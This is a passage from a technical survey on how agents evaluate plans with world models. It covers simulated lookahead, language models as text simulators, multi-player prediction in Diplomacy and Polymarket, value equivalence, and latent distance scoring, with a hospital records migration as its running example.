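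Kearns and his co-authors proved that a sampled tree covering a vanishing fraction of the full one is enough to find a near-optimal action, and that the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states. But each further step of lookahead multiplies the size of the tree by the number of actions times $C$, the number of samples per action. With 2 actions and 10 samples for each, looking 3 steps ahead takes 8,420 calls to the simulator. Looking 10 steps ahead takes about 10^13 calls, which would last more than 300 years at 1,000 calls per second. According to *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026), a planner that can only call the simulator and observe its outputs cannot avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

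Planners can reduce the computation in several ways. *Graph Sparse Sampling* lets branches share sampled states instead of growing a separate subtree from each. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) describes two older refinements, one that uses the results so far to choose which actions to sample next and one that uses bounds to drop branches that cannot be the best. Engineers who control physical machines have long used *model-predictive control*, which *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) adapts for language agents. The controller plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again.

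A simulator can also run the agent's own procedures. Patra, Mason and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models*, point out that planners usually work with simplified descriptions of actions, while the programs that carry out those actions contain loops, tests and responses to problems. It is difficult to keep the two consistent. Their planner, UPOM, runs the real procedures in a simulated world and picks the method with the best average result. To avoid very long rollouts, it can stop early and use a learned estimate of the rest. For the hospital, this would mean testing the actual conversion script, with its retries and error handling, instead of a plan step labeled "convert the records".

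### Language models as simulators

Most tasks given to language agents have no simulator, but a language model can stand in for one. It takes the current state and a candidate action, and describes in text the next state, such as a web page, a program's output or a user's reply. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), calls this a *text world model*.

Usually, the agent proposes several actions, and a language model predicts the result of each. Another model, or the same one with a different prompt, scores the predicted results, and the agent carries out the action whose predicted result scored best. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes this procedure for two agents, WMA and WebDreamer.

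Designers have to decide how much of the next state the model should predict. Li and colleagues report that models trained on recorded runs predict the complete next state with about 99% accuracy in structured text games. At that rate, a model would get 20 steps in a row right only about 82% of the time if errors were independent and nothing corrected them. A click may change only a few items on a web page thousands of words long, so WMA predicts just the change. This makes scoring easier, but the WebDreamer paper reports that descriptions of changes lose accuracy fastest as the agent looks further ahead.

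The agent's observations may also be a poor guide to what has happened. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file can change a system's state without producing any informative output. A model could therefore predict perfectly what the hospital's screen would show after a clean-up command, but fail to predict that the backup was lost.

Making only one prediction per action causes another problem. Plan A succeeds 90% of the time and plan B 97% of the time, so success is the most likely outcome of both. An evaluator that scored only those outcomes would give plan A 10 and plan B 8, and would choose the wrong plan. The evaluator has to sample many predictions per action, and the model has to predict failures about as often as they occur.

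### Predicting only some consequences

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) first ask a language model which actions are possible in the current state, then have it predict results only for those. They call these actions *affordances*, meaning actions that are likely to do what the agent intends. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is beside the block, but not when the hand is across the room.

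Choosing from a shortlist of actions can greatly reduce the number of attempts a random search takes. If a task has only one solution, a sequence of 5 actions, and the agent can choose from 20 actions at each step, random search takes 20^5 = 3.2 million attempts on average. With a shortlist of 4 actions that includes all the necessary ones, the average falls to 4^5 = 1,024. If the shortlist leaves out a necessary action, the search never succeeds.

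Khetarpal and colleagues therefore have the agent try actions outside the shortlist with a small probability. In the same example, if the shortlist is missing one of the five necessary actions, looking outside it a fifth of the time works best, and the search then takes about 50,000 attempts. The agent doesn't know the best probability in advance, but Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an adaptive method needs at most $e(2L+3)$ times as many attempts as the best setting, where $L$ is the length of the sequence and $e \approx 2.718$. This factor is about 35 for 5 actions. The extra search can only find actions that are already in the full model.

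Researchers tested the idea in a simulated robotics task in which an arm had to move blocks close together. With three blocks and a limit of four simulations, the full model never found a rewarding state. The partial model found one after 2.75 simulations on average, and the resulting plans finished the task in 5 steps. It made slightly more calls to the language model, 43 compared with 40, because it also had to produce the shortlist. When the researchers supplied a correct shortlist, the number of calls fell to about 16. With seven blocks, the average reward in the test environment was 0.21 for the partial model and −0.84 for the full one. These averages cover only four runs. In another test, errors in the shortlist ruined the search even though the simulator was perfect.

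The simulator in *Seer* (2026) serves agents that do research with software tools. It predicts only how a tool would respond to a given call and doesn't model the world behind the tool. The agent uses these predictions to compare several calls, but only the real response to the chosen call goes into its record. A wrong prediction can therefore lead to a poor choice without becoming a false fact that later choices rely on.

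An evaluator can also withhold predictions that look doubtful. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's confidence in a prediction by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of the text. A prediction with two pieces, given probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, would have a confidence of √0.36 = 0.6. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent chooses without seeing the prediction.

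Their system, WorldEvolver, also records earlier actions, their real results, and rules drawn from its own mistakes. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, an agent using a small Gemma model succeeded in 44.4% of tasks without predictions, 46.7% with unfiltered predictions and 52.2% with the filter. A task counted as a success if at least one of five attempts worked. On household tasks in ALFWorld, unfiltered predictions lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 49.3% to 43.3%, and the filter raised it to 50.8%.

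The filter helped in all eight combinations of model, agent design and task set. Filtered predictions beat no predictions in all four combinations with the weaker model, but in only two of the four with the stronger one, where the differences were within the margin of error. The stronger agent could already work out most consequences for itself. The method also depends on confidence indicating accuracy, and a model that has never encountered a certain kind of failure may confidently predict success.

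More accurate prediction improved planning surprisingly little. When Zhang and colleagues cleared WorldEvolver's memory before each run, it exactly predicted only 20.7% of observations in ScienceWorld, down from 51.6%. Clearing the memory before each planning task reduced success by only about 1 percentage point. Part of the reason is that the memory still carried over between the five attempts at each task. The agent could also see the real result of each action and adjust, and a wrong prediction does no harm unless it changes what the agent does.

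### When other people are acting too

In text games and on most web pages, little happens until the agent acts. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in two settings where others act at the same time. One was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets, then carry them all out at once. The other was Polymarket, where traders bet on future events and a share's price reflects the estimated chance of the event.

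Predicting the result of an action in such a setting takes two separate skills, as this formula shows:

$$P(\text{result} \mid \text{own action}) = \sum_{\text{others' actions}} P(\text{others' actions} \mid \text{own action}) \times P(\text{result} \mid \text{all actions})$$

The first factor describes what the others will do, and the second describes how the world responds to everyone's combined actions. To separate the two, Ni and colleagues asked the model for each prediction twice, once with everyone's actions given and once with only the agent's own. The model had to predict the whole next board in Diplomacy, and whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour in Polymarket.

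| Predictor | Diplomacy, everyone's orders | Diplomacy, own orders only | Polymarket, everyone's orders | Polymarket, own orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 20.8% | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.7% | 20.1% | 66.1% | 59.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5% | 7.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Simple baseline | 51.1% | 7.7% | 68.8% | 61.4% |

The Qwen models, with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, were trained on 20,000 examples in each setting. GPT-6-Sol was not trained on these examples and ran with little reasoning. The Diplomacy baseline assumes that every order it is given succeeds and that other units stay where they are. The Polymarket baseline is a conventional statistical model trained on all 687,000 examples.

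An exact match is a strict test because one misplaced fleet makes the whole board wrong. When units were scored one by one, the 8-billion-parameter model got 97.7 out of 100 with everyone's orders and 84.3 with only its own. Predicting that nothing would change scored 81.5, so without the others' orders the model did only slightly better than that.

With more training data, the models learned the rules but not how the other players would act. After training on 320,000 examples, the larger Qwen model exactly predicted 93.8% of boards when given everyone's orders, and 24.4% when given only the agent's. In the movement phases, where armies collide and support one another, those figures were 87.7% and 1.9%. Having the model trained on 20,000 examples predict the other players' orders before predicting the board raised its score only from 20.8% to 22.9%. In a separate test on games with negotiation,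 adding the players' messages made no difference to a fine-tuned model.

The loss was smaller in Polymarket and depended on how much the agent was doing. Knowing the other traders' orders improved the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point when the agent placed a large order, and by about 22 points when the agent did nothing. An evaluator can therefore trust a simulated result more when the agent's own action largely determines it. For the hospital, a simulator may accurately predict how the conversion script handles damaged records but poorly predict how many nurses will keep paper copies.

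Errors also built up over several steps. Ni and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model predict five Diplomacy phases in a row, using each predicted board as the start of the next phase. It still scored 94.1 on the unit-by-unit measure at the fifth step when given everyone's orders. It scored 55.4 with only the agent's own orders, compared with 86.5 when it also received the true board before every phase.

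The most worrying test for comparing plans changed the agent's orders. In some cases, the change made no difference to the next board, according to the game's rules engine, which works out the result of all the orders. The 8-billion-parameter model still predicted a difference in 59.6% of those cases when it had only the agent's orders, and in 29.4% when it had everyone's. Without the other players' orders, it can predict different behavior from them each time, so the two plans are compared under different conditions and their scores differ for reasons unrelated to the plans. GPT-6-Sol also gave inconsistent predictions for identical prompts. In a check of 17 groups of such prompts, its predicted changes were the same on every repetition in only 3. An evaluator should therefore score the same plan several times before treating a small difference between two plans as meaningful.

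### Plans that succeed only in the simulator

Ni and colleagues then had an agent play Diplomacy in games simulated by the language models, and checked its plans in the rules engine. The agent and its six opponents all used DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players. The agent succeeded if, after ten phases, it had at least as many supply centers (the territories that players compete for) as at the start.

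| Simulator | Orders given to the simulator | Success inside the simulator | Success of the same orders in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Agent's own | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Everyone's | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Agent's own | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Everyone's | 41.0% | 41.4% |

An agent that played directly in the engine succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the replayed orders. That gap exaggerates the simulator's faults, because the agent saw the real board before every phase, while the replayed orders were fixed in advance and the opponents could respond to what actually happened. But the same orders had succeeded 82.8% of the time in the simulator, so an evaluator that relied on it would have thought the plans about twice as likely to succeed as they were.

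A second experiment let the agent see the real board before each choice. In every movement phase, the agent sampled up to ten candidate sets of orders, a model predicted the next board for each, and the agent chose the set with the best prediction. The smaller Qwen model, trained on 320,000 examples, was nearly as useful as the engine when its input included the opponents' actual orders. When the input included only the agent's orders, choosing among ten candidates was barely better than taking the first. As the agent considered more candidates, the predicted gain kept growing but the real gain did not. This selection effect gets worse the harder a planner searches.

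No real player knows the opponents' orders in advance, so the good result shows how much a perfect forecast would help. Ni and colleagues recommend that agents plan against a range of possible responses instead of a single guess. The evaluator could sample many sets of opposing orders and test every candidate against the same sets, so that all candidates face equal conditions. The evaluator would still need a reasonable forecast of how people behave. The opponents in these experiments were copies of one fixed program, and human players who learn during a game might be harder to predict.

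### Where imagined consequences have helped

The same Diplomacy models were more useful for training. Ni and colleagues taught a small language model to copy the agent's orders from successful games, some played in the engine and some imagined by the 1.7-billion-parameter simulator, which was given only the agent's orders. After training on 1,000 real games, the new player succeeded in 47.5% of its own games in the engine. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised this to 53.5%, while adding 1,000 real ones instead raised it to 54.0%. Training on 2,000 imagined games alone gave 47.5%. Each figure comes from 200 games, so differences of a few points mean little. Imagined games probably work better for training because the orders to be copied came from DipNet. The player can learn from sensible orders on plausible boards, even if the real opponents would not have produced those boards.

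Results with software tools were mixed. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested agents on 24 tasks that each required tools from two or three services. An ordinary agent, which made real calls and reacted to the results, scored 36.1 out of 100 overall. The best simulating agent, which searched through imagined tool responses before making any real call, scored 44.8. It also scored higher for filling in the details of each call correctly (61.0, compared with 31.3), and all its calls worked, compared with 77.7% of the ordinary agent's.

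However, its score for fulfilling the task fell from 46.8 to 32.8. The simulating agents settled the whole plan in advance and, to save money, did not revise it in response to real feedback. The ordinary agent made more failed calls but could recover from them. The experiment did not test an agent that used both simulation and real feedback, which might beat either kind. Simulation also took more computing. The ordinary agent used about 49,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, while the simulating agent that used the most tokens needed 302,000.

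Imagined results are most attractive when real tests are very expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose better ways of training other language models. They estimate that testing every proposal in a typical training run of this kind would take 25,600 real experiments and cost more than $16 million. Instead, they had GPT-6-Sol predict how much each proposal would help, using a record of real experiments that grew from 100 to about 200, and used the predictions as rewards. Producing the data this way cost about $40,000.

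The researchers then tested the trained model's proposals in real experiments on tasks it had not seen. For models that write text from left to right, the average improvement was 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. GPT-6-Sol's own proposals improved the measure by 6.51, and Qwen's proposals before training worsened it by 7.94. Lin and colleagues regularly ran real experiments on some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the results to its record. Without those additions, the predictor's accuracy at telling which of two proposals was better fell from 0.72 to 0.37 during training, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

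## Learned representations that keep only what matters

A simulator that predicts every item on a web page, or every unit on a game board, uses much of its computation on details that don't affect the choice of plan. An evaluator can instead learn a compressed description of the world and compare plans using only that. The description can leave out almost everything, as long as it keeps the information that determines which plan is better. That information depends on the evaluator's objective and on how many kinds of plan it has to compare.

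### When a false model is good enough

Planners usually work out the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. Suppose a function $v$ gives a number to every state, and a *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *Bellman update*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, looks one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = E\bigl[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\bigr]$$

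Here $A$ is the action the policy picks in state $s$, $r(s,A)$ is the immediate reward, $S'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Repeating the update from any starting $v$ converges to the true value of following the policy. A model of the world affects the result only through the rewards and next-state probabilities it supplies.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. An evaluator that uses only those policies and functions can use either model, even if one of them is inaccurate.

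Suppose the hospital can convert its records with either of two tools. The new system will be running on Monday either way, but the conversion may leave the old database locked. Tool 1 costs 1 and leaves the database readable with probability 0.3. Tool 2 costs 3 and leaves it readable with probability 0.8. Ignoring discounting, the updates for two different objectives are:

| Objective | Value if readable | Value if locked | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
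|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system running | 10 | 10 | −1 + 10 = 9 | −3 + 10 = 7 |
| New system running, with a way back | 10 | 4 | −1 + 5.8 = 4.8 | −3 + 8.8 = 5.8 |

If only the new system matters, a model can merge "readable" and "locked" into one state and still produce exactly 9 and 7. A model that wrongly predicts that tool 1 never locks the database can also produce these values. Neither model is acceptable if the hospital also wants a way back. In the merged model, both tools lead to the same state, so tool 1 always looks better by 2 because it costs 2 less. The correct update puts tool 2 ahead by 1.

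### More objectives leave fewer acceptable models

Grimm and his co-authors proved that adding policies or functions to the sets can only remove models from the acceptable class. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true model is left, or none if the evaluator's models don't include it.

They also bounded how fast this happens. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a table of next-state probabilities contains $(S-1)SA$ free numbers. Suppose the evaluator uses $m$ policies and $k$ functions, none of which is just a combination of the others. The number of dimensions in which an acceptable table can still vary is then at most

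$$S\,(SA - mk)$$

With 10 states and 4 actions, the table has 360 free numbers. With 4 policies, using 5 functions leaves at most 200 dimensions, and using 10 leaves none. Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents with long-range goals similarly showed that a wider range of goals requires a more accurate model.

A model that gives the right update for two functions also gives it for any weighted sum of them. If the hospital's objective is a weighted sum of money, safety and delay, a model that handles each of the three correctly will handle any weights, so the managers can change the weights without needing a new model. This covers one step of lookahead. Planning several steps ahead also requires the right updates for the values of the states in between, which may not be combinations of the original three.

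Training usually selects the model that makes the recorded events most probable. Grimm and colleagues showed that this can fail to select an acceptable model even when one is available. For example, a small model of the hospital's computers might fit the data best by predicting the constantly changing screen layouts and ignoring the occasional locked database.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proposes a less demanding condition. The model must give the correct long-run value of each policy, but not the correct update for arbitrary functions. Even when the condition covers every policy, many false models can satisfy it, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. The model can be completely wrong about any part of the state that never affects the value of any policy, such as the background of an image.

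The guarantee requires correct values for every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4^10, or about a million, such policies. A model that is correct for all but one of them might undervalue that one, which might be the only optimal policy. In practice, designers train the model on the policies the agent actually tries. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model, already minimizes an upper bound on this kind of error. A change based on their analysis slightly but significantly improved MuZero's performance on Atari games.

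### Summaries of the past

An agent usually can't observe the whole state, so it has to choose actions based on a summary of what it has seen and done. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two conditions under which such a summary loses nothing relevant to that choice. Together with the next action, the summary must determine the expected reward and the probability of each possible next summary. The paper calls a summary that meets both conditions an *information state*.

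A complete list of probabilities for the hidden states qualifies, but calculating it requires an exact model of the world. A window of recent observations often does not qualify. For example, an agent that remembers only its last ten tool outputs may plan to switch the hospital back to its old system, having forgotten that it deleted the backup on Friday.

An *approximate information state* meets the conditions with some error. Suppose the expected rewards are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and the predictions of the next summary are wrong by at most $\delta$. If the agent plans as if the summary were exact, it loses at most

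$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\bigl[\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\rho(V)\bigr]$$

compared with the best policy that uses the entire history. The factor $\rho(V)$ measures how much the planned value varies between summaries. Confusing two summaries therefore does little harm if they have similar values.

For one common measure of prediction error, $\rho(V)$ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The discounted total is then at most 10, and $\rho(V)$ is at most 5. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and no event's probability is wrong by more than 0.01, so $\delta$ is 0.02, the bound is 20 × (0.01 + 0.09) = 2, a fifth of the maximum total. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the same errors give a bound of 200, twice the maximum total of 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only for fairly short plans or very small errors.

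The two errors are still useful as training targets. Sinha and Mahajan report that penalizing them while an agent learned its summary significantly improved the agent's performance in the larger, more complicated grid worlds they tested.

### Planning by distance to a goal image

These methods assume the agent can predict rewards, but a robot's designers may find it easier to supply a picture of the result they want, such as a block in its target position. Many recent planners score plans by how closely the predicted result resembles such a picture.

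A neural network called an *encoder* turns the current image and the goal image into latent representations, which are lists of numbers. For each candidate sequence of actions, a second network, the *predictor*, predicts the latent representation at the end of the sequence. The score is the squared distance between that prediction and the goal's representation, and a lower score is better. The same model can score plans for any goal that someone has a picture of.

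The planner improves its candidates by the *cross-entropy method*. It draws action sequences at random from a bell curve, keeps the best-scoring ones (the *elites*), fits a new curve to them and draws again. For example, if a plan were just the distance to push a block, and the elites averaged 3 cm, the next draws would center on 3 cm.

After the last round, the planner adopts the average of the elites without ever scoring it. If half the elites go left around an obstacle and half go right, their average may run straight into it. Some planners replan after carrying out each part of the plan, as in model-predictive control.

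### Comparing scores with real results

Planners of this kind often succeed, but that doesn't show how well the score picks plans. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tests this for two published models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, by running the planners' candidate sequences in the simulator, always from the same starting state. It uses four tasks, with 144 episodes each: moving a ball around a U-shaped maze (PointMaze), reaching another room through a door (Wall), pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T), and moving a robot's gripper to a point beyond a wall (from the MetaWorld collection).

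The *true cost* $J$ of a candidate is its final distance from the goal divided by the largest distance that counts as success, so a candidate succeeds if $J$ is below 1. In episode $i$, let $\hat{c}_i$ be the top-scored candidate, $J_i^*$ the lowest true cost among the candidates and $\bar{J}_i$ their average true cost. The *normalised regret* is

$$NR = \frac{\sum_i \bigl(J_i(\hat{c}_i) - J_i^*\bigr)}{\sum_i \bigl(\bar{J}_i - J_i^*\bigr)}$$

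Normalised regret is 0 if the score always picks the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than chance. Suppose the true costs in a single episode are 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. A random pick has an average cost of 1.5, which is 1 worse than the best. If the score picks the candidate with a cost of 1, it is 0.5 worse than the best, so the normalised regret is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

On PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, the score always beat chance, but it usually did worst on the candidates from the final round of the search. For JEPA-WM on PointMaze, normalised regret was 0.39 in the first round and 0.61 in the last. Earlier rounds had removed the candidates that were easy to identify as bad by score, leaving similar ones that were harder to tell apart.

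Results on MetaWorld were worse. The score was barely better than chance on the final candidates (0.94). Among action sequences recorded in the training data, the ones it ranked highest were much worse than chance (1.99). In 26% of episodes, at least one recorded sequence would have succeeded, but the score never ranked a successful one first.

Zhang and Li then scored each candidate on the image it actually led to instead of the predicted one. On PointMaze this reduced normalised regret from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the error there came from the predictor. On Push-T it reduced regret only from 0.58 to 0.53, so the error there came mainly from the distance measure.

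Min and colleagues made a similar substitution with LeWM, a model that learns its own encoder. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must reach a target, the rank correlation between scores and true results rose from 0.46 to 0.98. On Push-T it rose from 0.19 to 0.63, a much larger improvement than Zhang and Li found with other models and candidates. On Cube, which involves moving a block, the score remained uninformative. An evaluator's designers therefore have to run this test on their own model and task to learn which part to repair.

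### Success rates are weak evidence about the score

Zhang and Li also varied how hard the planner searched. The small search had 5 rounds of 64 candidates, and the full search had 30 rounds of 300, the setting published with the models. For JEPA-WM, the percentages of success were:

| Task and search | At least one finalist succeeds | Top-scored finalist | Random finalist | One plan, no replanning | With replanning |
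|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 61.8 | 89.6 |
| PointMaze, full | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| Push-T, small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| Push-T, full | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Wall, small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| Wall, full | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 87.5 |

With the small search on PointMaze, the final candidates included a successful sequence in 130 of the 144 episodes, but the top-scored candidate succeeded in only 81. Better selection alone would have prevented 49 of the 63 failures.

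With the full search, the top-scored finalist succeeded 75.7% of the time, no better than a random finalist at 76.9%. The score was still useful for guiding the search toward better candidates. On PointMaze, about 10% of candidates succeeded in the first round of the small search, compared with 34% in its last round and 77% in the last round of the full search.

Replanning raised success on PointMaze to about 90% with either search. Those two figures alone don't show that selection by the score missed more than a third of the available successes with one search and was no better than chance with the other. A high success rate shows that the encoder, predictor, score, search and replanning work well together, but it is weak evidence about the score alone. Zhang and Li recommend also reporting success without replanning and a direct measurement of the ranking.

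Whether replanning helps also depends on the task. On PointMaze, replanning with small searches succeeded in 89.6% of episodes and examined at most 1,920 sequences per episode, while a single full search examined 9,000 and succeeded in 77.1%. On Push-T, replanning with a total of 1,920 sequences succeeded in 36.1% of episodes, while a single search of the same size succeeded in 48.6%.

The figures without replanning are more relevant to the hospital's weekend switch, because staff may be unable to correct a bad choice once the old system is off. The measurements cover two models in simulation, and only the first decision of each episode. They would be hard to repeat on a real robot, since every candidate has to start from exactly the same state.

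### Distances that respect walls

One reason for misranking is that a state can look close to the goal even when the goal is hard to reach from there. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that planners failed on distant goals even with exact predictions, because the measured distance to a goal doesn't estimate whether it is reachable. A ball on the wrong side of a wall may be only a few pixels from its goal, and moving it towards the door may make the image look less like the goal at first.

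In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained a small network to adjust the latent representations before the planner compares them. They started the ball near the goal, where the ordinary distance works well, and recorded the successful runs. Later images in a successful run usually show the task closer to completion, so they trained the network to give those images a lower cost. They then moved the starting positions farther away and repeated the process.

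In DotWall, a task with two rooms and a doorway, success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 cases. Most of the improvement came from the 25 cases in which the ball started in the other room, where successes rose from 6 to 24. In the researchers' version of PointMaze, success rose from 41 to 48 of 50. The adjusted distance also ordered positions better when they moved the wall and the door, agreeing with the true path lengths for 85.8% of pairs, up from 71.9%.

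The method needs a signal of success and many practice runs (more than 6,000 for DotWall). It also needs starting positions all around the goal, and their number grows rapidly when a state has more than a few dimensions. The hospital can't practice thousands of migrations with starting points that range from nearly finished to barely begun.

Another remedy uses only recorded images. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the latent representations lie near a curved surface, and that the planner should measure distance along it. For example, the ends of a horseshoe might be 2 units apart in a straight line, but an agent that can't leave the horseshoe might have to travel 10 units between them.

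To estimate the longer distance, the method links each recorded representation to its nearest neighbors and finds the shortest path through the links. If $q$ is the predicted result, $g$ is the goal, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are recorded representations near them, the cost is the smallest value of

$$\lVert q - v_i\rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - g\rVert$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path between $v_i$ and $v_j$. When $q$ and $g$ are already close neighbors, the planner uses the ordinary distance.

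For the farthest goals, this raised LeWM's success rate from 27% to 95% on TwoRoom, another task with a doorway, and from 81% to 100% on Reacher. The gains were smaller on Cube, from 35% to 51%, and on Push-T, from 13% to 28%. Letting the original planner examine four times as many candidates added at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

The researchers also replaced the predictor with the simulator. On TwoRoom's farthest goals, the planner then succeeded in 19% of cases with the ordinary distance and in all of them with the new one. On Push-T, it still succeeded in only 36% of cases with the new distance. Tasks that involve contact are difficult because two situations that look nearly identical in images can turn out very differently. For example, a gripper a few millimetres from a block can't lift it. The links also work in both directions, so they can't represent an action the agent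 can't undo.

### Information that the distance barely uses

A representation can contain the right information and still produce a poor ranking of plans. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains this with *metric leverage*, the average contribution that one direction in the representation makes to the squared distance, which equals twice the variance in that direction. Suppose one coordinate records a block's position with a variance of 0.01, and another records irrelevant shading with a variance of 1. Their average contributions are 0.02 and 2, so the block accounts for only about 1% of the distance. A program that reads off the position can magnify the small coordinate, but the planner's distance uses the coordinates at their original scale.

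Hu and colleagues therefore trained LeWM so that its latent distances correlated with distances between the physical states that matter for the task. With one version of the cross-entropy method, this raised average success by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points on five tasks. Training the model only to make the physical state easy to read gave less consistent gains.

They also proved a bound on how much worse the chosen candidate can be than the best one. With perfect predictions, the excess in squared distance from the goal is at most

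$$2 s_q \sqrt{M(1-\rho)}$$

where $M$ is the number of candidates, $s_q$ is the standard deviation of their true squared distances, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the latent and true squared distances. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, the bound is still about 3.5 standard deviations. A high correlation over all the candidates therefore guarantees little about the one at the top.

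*Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) reports experiments that support the distinction between storing information and using it. In one block-stacking task, the robot's hand had to end within 2 cm of its target, but hand positions read from LeWM's representation were typically off by 3.2 cm. Training on the recorded hand positions cut the error to 0.14 cm, but training on the hand alone did not raise the success rate. Training on both the hand and the block raised it by about 5 points. On a coffee-machine task, training on the hand and the coffee pod together made no significant difference, while training on the pod alone added 3.9 points.

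### Choosing models by the decisions they produce

Developers usually choose between models by prediction error. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, measure instead the part of the error that can change the order of the candidates. If $c_k$ is the cost of candidate $k$ calculated from its real result and $\hat{c}_k$ is the predicted cost, the *decision-relevant residual* is

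$$DRR = \inf_{a>0,\,b}\; \max_k \bigl|a\hat{c}_k + b - c_k\bigr|$$

This is the largest prediction error that remains after the best possible rescaling and shifting, neither of which affects the ranking. The chosen candidate's cost exceeds the lowest cost by at most twice this error.

Suppose three plans have costs of 1, 2 and 4. A model that predicts 12, 14 and 18 is far off, but halving its predictions and subtracting 5 makes them exact, so its residual is 0. A model that predicts 1.6, 1.4 and 4 is much closer, but its lowest prediction is for the second plan, and choosing that plan gives a loss of 1 compared with the first. Its residual is about 0.58, which allows a loss of up to 1.15.

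Lu and colleagues trained two models further, reducing each one's prediction error by 23%. On Push-T, this closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and those it would have made with perfect predictions. On Cube, it closed only 8%. The residual fell by 19% on Push-T and by 3% on Cube. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, the improvement in choices correlated more strongly with the reduction in the residual (rank correlation 0.82) than with the reduction in squared prediction error (0.61).

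Measuring decisions is useful for diagnosis, but using the measurements to pick one model helped very little. The copy that made the best choices on development data, out of three trained, beat the average copy in only 10 of the 18 combinations. Combining the copies' scores, with a penalty for disagreement, worked better because errors that the copies do not share partly cancel. On Push-T, this raised LeWM's success with replanning from 89.6% to 92.0%. A single copy that examined three times as many candidates reached 89.3%.

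The gains from the different remedies were:

| Remedy | What it needs | Gain in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Learned goal cost (Mylonas and Spyropoulos) | practice runs and a success signal | 14 and 44 |
| Distance along the surface (You and colleagues) | recorded images | 15 to 67 for the farthest goals |
| Calibrated distances (Hu and colleagues) | recorded physical states | 2.5 to 10.2 |
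| Training on the quantities that define success (Hara and Suzuki) | recorded physical states | −0.6 to 5.1 |
| Combining three copies (Lu and colleagues) | three trained copies | 2.4 on Push-T, 0.5 on average |

The studies used different models, tasks and starting success rates, so the table doesn't rank the remedies. The largest gains came from tasks with walls or distant goals, where the ordinary distance was badly wrong. There was little left to gain where the planner already succeeded about 90% of the time.

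A better ranking of candidates doesn't always produce more successes. Zhang and Li trained a new scorer for PointMaze that halved the regret on a fixed set of candidates. But when the planner used it to choose among its own candidates, success fell from 33 to 28 of 48 episodes. The fixed test measured the ball's velocity as well as its position, while success depended only on position. In most of the episodes lost with the new scorer, the chosen plan ended closer to the goal by the combined measure but no closer in position.

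### Outcomes that only look good

All these planners judge an outcome by an image of it or by numbers computed from that image. If two outcomes produce the same image, they have the same latent representation and therefore the same score. Using a better encoder, predictor or distance measure, or searching longer, can't separate them.

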